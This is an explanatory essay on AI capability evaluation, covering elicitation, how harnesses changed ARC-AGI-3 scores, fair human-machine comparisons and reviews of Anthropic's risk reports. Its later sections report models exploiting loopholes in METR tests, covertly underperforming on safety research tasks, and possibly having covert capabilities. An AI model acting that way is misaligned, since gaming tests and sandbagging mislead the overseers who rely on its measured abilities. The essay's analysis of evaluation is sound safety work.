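Failures can be harder to interpret than successes. Suppose a tester gives a language model 299 customers' letters in French, and every reply is useless. By the same arithmetic as for a run without failures, the tester can be 95% confident that the model would answer fewer than 1% of such letters well under the test's conditions. But the model might do much better with clearer instructions, a dictionary or more time.

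Leaving aside the condition about trying, Harding and Sharadin's definition gives "can" and "cannot" different forms:

- *Can*: there is at least one set of background conditions under which the model reliably succeeds.
- *Cannot*: there is no set of background conditions under which the model reliably succeeds.

Because reliable success under any one set of conditions establishes "can", a tester could establish "cannot" by testing alone only by covering every set. With 50 wordings, 6 levels of reasoning effort, 4 sets of tools and 5 time limits, there are 6,000 combinations, and trying 299 letters under each would take about 1.8 million replies. If the tester instead tries 299 combinations chosen at random and all fail, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the 6,000 work. But as many as 59 could still work, and one is enough for "can". Even testing all 6,000 would not be enough,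 because there are always more wordings than the 50 tested.

A claim of inability therefore depends on *elicitation*, the search for background conditions under which a system shows what it can do.

### Two scores on the same benchmark

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% in the standard one. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these figures from ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The score compares a model's efficiency with a human baseline, so 70.3% does not mean that the model solved 70.3% of the games.

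The setups differ in their *harness*, which The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* defines as the software around a model. The harness determines which tools the model can use and what information carries over between requests. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the standard harness keeps only the notes the model saves. The adapted harness preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

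ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a fuller comparison for the previous model, GPT-6 Astra:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the adapted harness, reasoning effort hardly affects success in these games, but a tester with only the standard harness would think success depends heavily on it. The adapted runs cost less at every effort level, so greater spending doesn't explain their higher scores.

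OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two features of the official harness that held back an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. After each action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped messages with summaries, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs with GPT-6 Astra later showed a gap in the same direction.

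### Where the model ends

The two scores could belong to one system whose ability the standard harness masks, or to two different systems.

Carro and colleagues separate a system's *identity conditions* from its *operational context*. The identity conditions include its architecture, parameters, version and any fine-tuning (further training for some purpose). The operational context includes settings, tools and the budget for each run. On this division, both harnesses are part of the context, so there is only one system, and the standard harness masks its ability, much as panic masks a candidate's French. The design of the adapted harness supports this view, because it mostly gives the model back its own earlier work and supplies no knowledge of the games.

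But a network's parameters don't change during a game, so anything it remembers from one request to the next has to be stored by other software. One could therefore say that the ability to play a long game belongs to the network together with its store, and that changing the store makes a new system. The Next Web's title takes this view when it credits the high score to the harness. But this argument proves too much. Software must also show the network each frame and carry out its moves, so the network alone couldn't finish a game under either harness and would have no score.

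A more useful question is how much the added part contributes to the result. If a tester gives a model a calculator and asks for the product of two 20-digit numbers, almost any model that can copy digits will succeed, and its success is mainly evidence about the calculator. Memory aids don't ensure success in this way. With retained reasoning and summaries, GPT-5.6 Sol still scored only 38.3%, while GPT-6 Astra scored over 96% at every level of effort with similar help. The comparison is rough because the models played different sets of games, but it suggests that the networks account for much of the difference in scores.

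ARC Prize also ran GPT-6 Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and model the patrols. ARC Prize treats such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. This case falls between the memory and calculator cases, because the model wrote the programs itself but needed a computer to run them.

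Which combination matters depends on the purpose of the test. A company that buys a chatbot, for example, needs results for the harness it will use. ARC Prize reports both scores because one compares models through the same minimal interface, while the other shows how well each model does with the features its provider designed for it. Someone who wants to rule out a danger needs a much broader claim. Other people may put the network in a harness that the tester never tried, or that nobody has written yet, and calling the result a new system would not make it any safer.

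### Fair comparisons between people and machines

The choice of harness also affects whether a comparison with people is fair. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that a machine may fail where a person succeeds because of a superficial limit on its performance rather than a lack of competence. Psychologists already allow for such limits in infants. Babies may drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands, not because they know nothing about gravity. They stare longer at objects that seem to float than at objects resting on a surface, which suggests that they expect unsupported objects to fall.

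Firestone recommends three ways to make comparisons fairer, and illustrates each with a study of image recognition.

One way to compare machines with people fairly is to give the machines human limits. Tiny changes to a picture of a cat can make a network call it a dog, although people see no difference. But human eyes blur fine detail, so researchers looked for changes that would still fool networks that received the picture through a model of the retina. These changes made the cat look more like a dog to people too, and people who saw the picture briefly called it a dog.

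Researchers can also test people under the limits that machines face. Some networks confidently label meaningless patterns "crossword puzzle" or "bagel", but they have to choose from a fixed list of labels. When people had to choose from such labels, they agreed with the networks more often than by chance.

A fair comparison between people and machines may also need different test materials for each. People can recognise an object from a small part of a photograph, but below a certain size their accuracy drops sharply. Networks' accuracy on the same fragments declined gradually, and researchers concluded that machine vision works differently. But they had selected the fragments for people, and on fragments selected for machines, the networks' accuracy also dropped sharply.

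It is harder to compare models with people fairly on *ARC-AGI-3*. The roughly 500 members of the public who set its human baseline could remember what they had been thinking two moves earlier. Under the standard harness, a model can do this only through its notes, so the adapted harness is fairer in that respect. But ARC Prize points out that its human players had no scratch pad or code interpreter, so even the standard harness gives a model something they lacked.

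People also disagree about what the ability includes. ARC Prize deliberately lets the model decide what is worth writing down, and believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. If choosing good notes is part of the ability, a low score in the standard harness reveals a weakness in that ability, but if the ability is only to work out unfamiliar games, poor notes are a performance limit. *ARC-AGI-3* can't settle this disagreement, because it is about what to call the ability. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) uses the same distinction between competence and performance to examine how to compare language models fairly with people.

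### When the excuses run out

If every failure might be due to some performance limit, it seems that no failure could count against an ability, and nobody could be justified in saying that a system cannot do something. For example, someone could say that a tourist who knows only *bonjour* would speak fluent French under conditions nobody has tried.

Firestone replies that researchers can test the excuses. Chimpanzees raised near people don't learn to speak English, but this might be because they have the wrong vocal tract. To find out, researchers taught American Sign Language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky. Nim lived with a human family and learned some signs and short phrases, but never acquired the grammar. Since he failed even when he didn't need to speak, his vocal tract is a poor explanation for the failure.

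Firestone's example for machines is a study of nine image-recognition networks trained on puzzles with abstract shapes. The networks easily learned to tell whether two shapes were touching, or whether one enclosed the other, but did little or no better than chance at telling whether two shapes were the same. Human limits can't explain this, because people did better. On one puzzle, people needed six examples, while the best network was not significantly above chance after a million. The choice of labels can't explain it either, because people and networks had the same two. The pictures were not specially suited to people, and even ducklings can learn similar tasks.

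Firestone admits that some other test might reveal the ability, but fewer alternative explanations for the failure remain on which to base such a test. The conclusion also concerns only networks of that design and how efficiently they learn. Firestone mentions a different design that dealt with the problem through inefficient brute force.

An excuse for a failed test should be taken seriously if it predicts that removing a particular obstacle will improve performance. OpenAI attributed GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 13.3% to lost memory, which implied that the score would rise if the model kept its memory. When it did, the score nearly tripled. If the score had not changed, lost memory would no longer have been a good excuse. Saying only that the tourist might speak French under *some* conditions predicts nothing, so it gives no reason to doubt that the tourist can't speak French.

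### Bounding a claim of inability

An evaluator can replace "the model cannot do this" with a claim that has stated limits, such as "Three engineers spent two weeks and $50,000 on prompts and tools, and never got the model above 4% on these tasks." This doesn't rule out success with more work, but readers can compare the evaluators' effort with the effort other people are likely to make, and can see what to try next.

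A low score is weak evidence that a system lacks an ability if the testers did not do enough to elicit it. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* discusses a test of whether that model could time harmful actions strategically. Anthropic, the model's developer, judged that it had under-elicited the model enough to undermine confidence in the result. A system's training may also make it perform below its ability, as happened with GPT-6 Astra on tasks framed as safety research. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, however, Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI researcher who had no evidence that this was strategic.

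Fine-tuning is a stronger test than rewording the question. A few hundred worked examples can teach a model what form of answer the tester wants, or weaken a habit of refusing. If the model still fails, a misunderstanding about the format is unlikely to be the reason. The million examples in the study of shapes made that explanation unlikely there too.

Success after fine-tuning is harder to interpret, because the training may have taught the ability instead of uncovering it. Firestone describes networks that called a cat with an elephant's skin an elephant, because they relied on texture. After researchers trained such networks on pictures whose texture didn't help identify the object, they relied on shape and called it a cat. Firestone concludes that the networks could already use shape but hadn't needed to. A more cautious conclusion is that networks of this kind could learn to use shape.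 The less training it takes, the more plausible it is that the ability was already there. For example, fifty examples could hardly teach a model French, so a model that answers in French after seeing them probably knew the language already.

Easier component tasks provide another kind of bound. If every way of doing a job involves a certain step, then

probability of doing the job ≤ probability of doing the step

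under the same conditions. Suppose a model can work out what a customer wants in only 10% of French letters. It can then answer at most 10% of them by understanding the request, however good its French prose is. Component tasks are also cheaper to run, and may show improvement between models while scores for the whole job are still zero. The weak point is the assumption that there is no way around the step. A tester might assume that a player has to plan every route through a maze in its head, and underestimate a model that writes a program to do it.

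Finally, an evaluator can require a margin between the best score found and the level that would cause concern. If that level were 50% on ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra's 17.5% at low effort in the standard harness would look safely below it, but the adapted harness raised the score by 80.5 points. At maximum effort, the gain was 35.9 points. A margin based on past gains is only an estimate, since the next harness might bring a larger gain, but evaluators who have tried few ways to raise the score should leave a larger margin than those who have tried many.

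The rule for what counts as success can matter even more than the harness. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's *50% time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long people take, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often broke rules or exploited loopholes in these tests. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that the model's time horizon was about 11.3 hours if such attempts counted as failures and over 270 hours if they counted as successes. Leaving them out removed so much data that the estimate was too uncertain to use. If the level of concern were 40 hours, the choice between the first two rules would determine whether the model exceeded it. METR did not consider any of the figures a robust measurement.

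Developers nevertheless have to decide whether a model has reached a threshold. Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement and that the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol had not. Strong results in a single setup could justify the verdict on Astra, but the verdict on Sol also depends on how it would perform in setups that OpenAI didn't try.

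### Anthropic's risk reports

In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automating research and development. An important part of the case was that Opus 4.6 was not capable enough. Failed tests would ordinarily support this claim, but the model had saturated many of the available tests, and high scores can't show that a model is unable to do something. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff.

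A survey may find abilities that a test would miss, because staff use a model on real work, with good tools and for longer than most tests last. But 16 colleagues probably use similar tools in similar ways, so they could all miss an ability that a different setup would reveal. Their answers also depend on what each person thinks automating research would involve. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim, though the risk could still have been very low.

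By the summer, the margin had narrowed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR had extensive access to private data this time. It agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These judgements are compatible because the threshold is meant to be crossed before the danger arises.

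Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also considers whether models might cause harm by pursuing aims that nobody intended, which it calls misalignment. It first argues that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", such as the ability to carry out a harmful task unnoticed. It also argues that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely and that safeguards would probably prevent many kinds of harm. The limitations Anthropic lists include the possibilities that the models have stronger covert capabilities than it believes and that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

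Three METR researchers examined this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly lightweight and relied solely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but made no redactions.

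To see why this judgement depends on a claim of inability, we can split the probability of harm into three factors:

P(harm) = P(able) × P(attempts it, if able) × P(safeguards fail, if it attempts it)

Suppose, for illustration, that the probability that the model is able to cause the harm is 1%, and the other two factors are 10% and 20%. The risk is then 0.02%. If a new harness raised the first probability to 50%, the risk would rise to only 1%, because the other two factors would still limit it. A reviewer with no confidence in those two factors would have to set both to 100%, and the same discovery would then raise the risk from 1% to 50%.

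Jurkovic and colleagues did not quantify these factors, but their argument rests mostly on the models' limited capabilities, so any ability that elicitation missed would weaken it. It also applies only to the models they considered, and newer models can perform much better. On ARC-AGI-3 with the benchmark's own harness, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in November.
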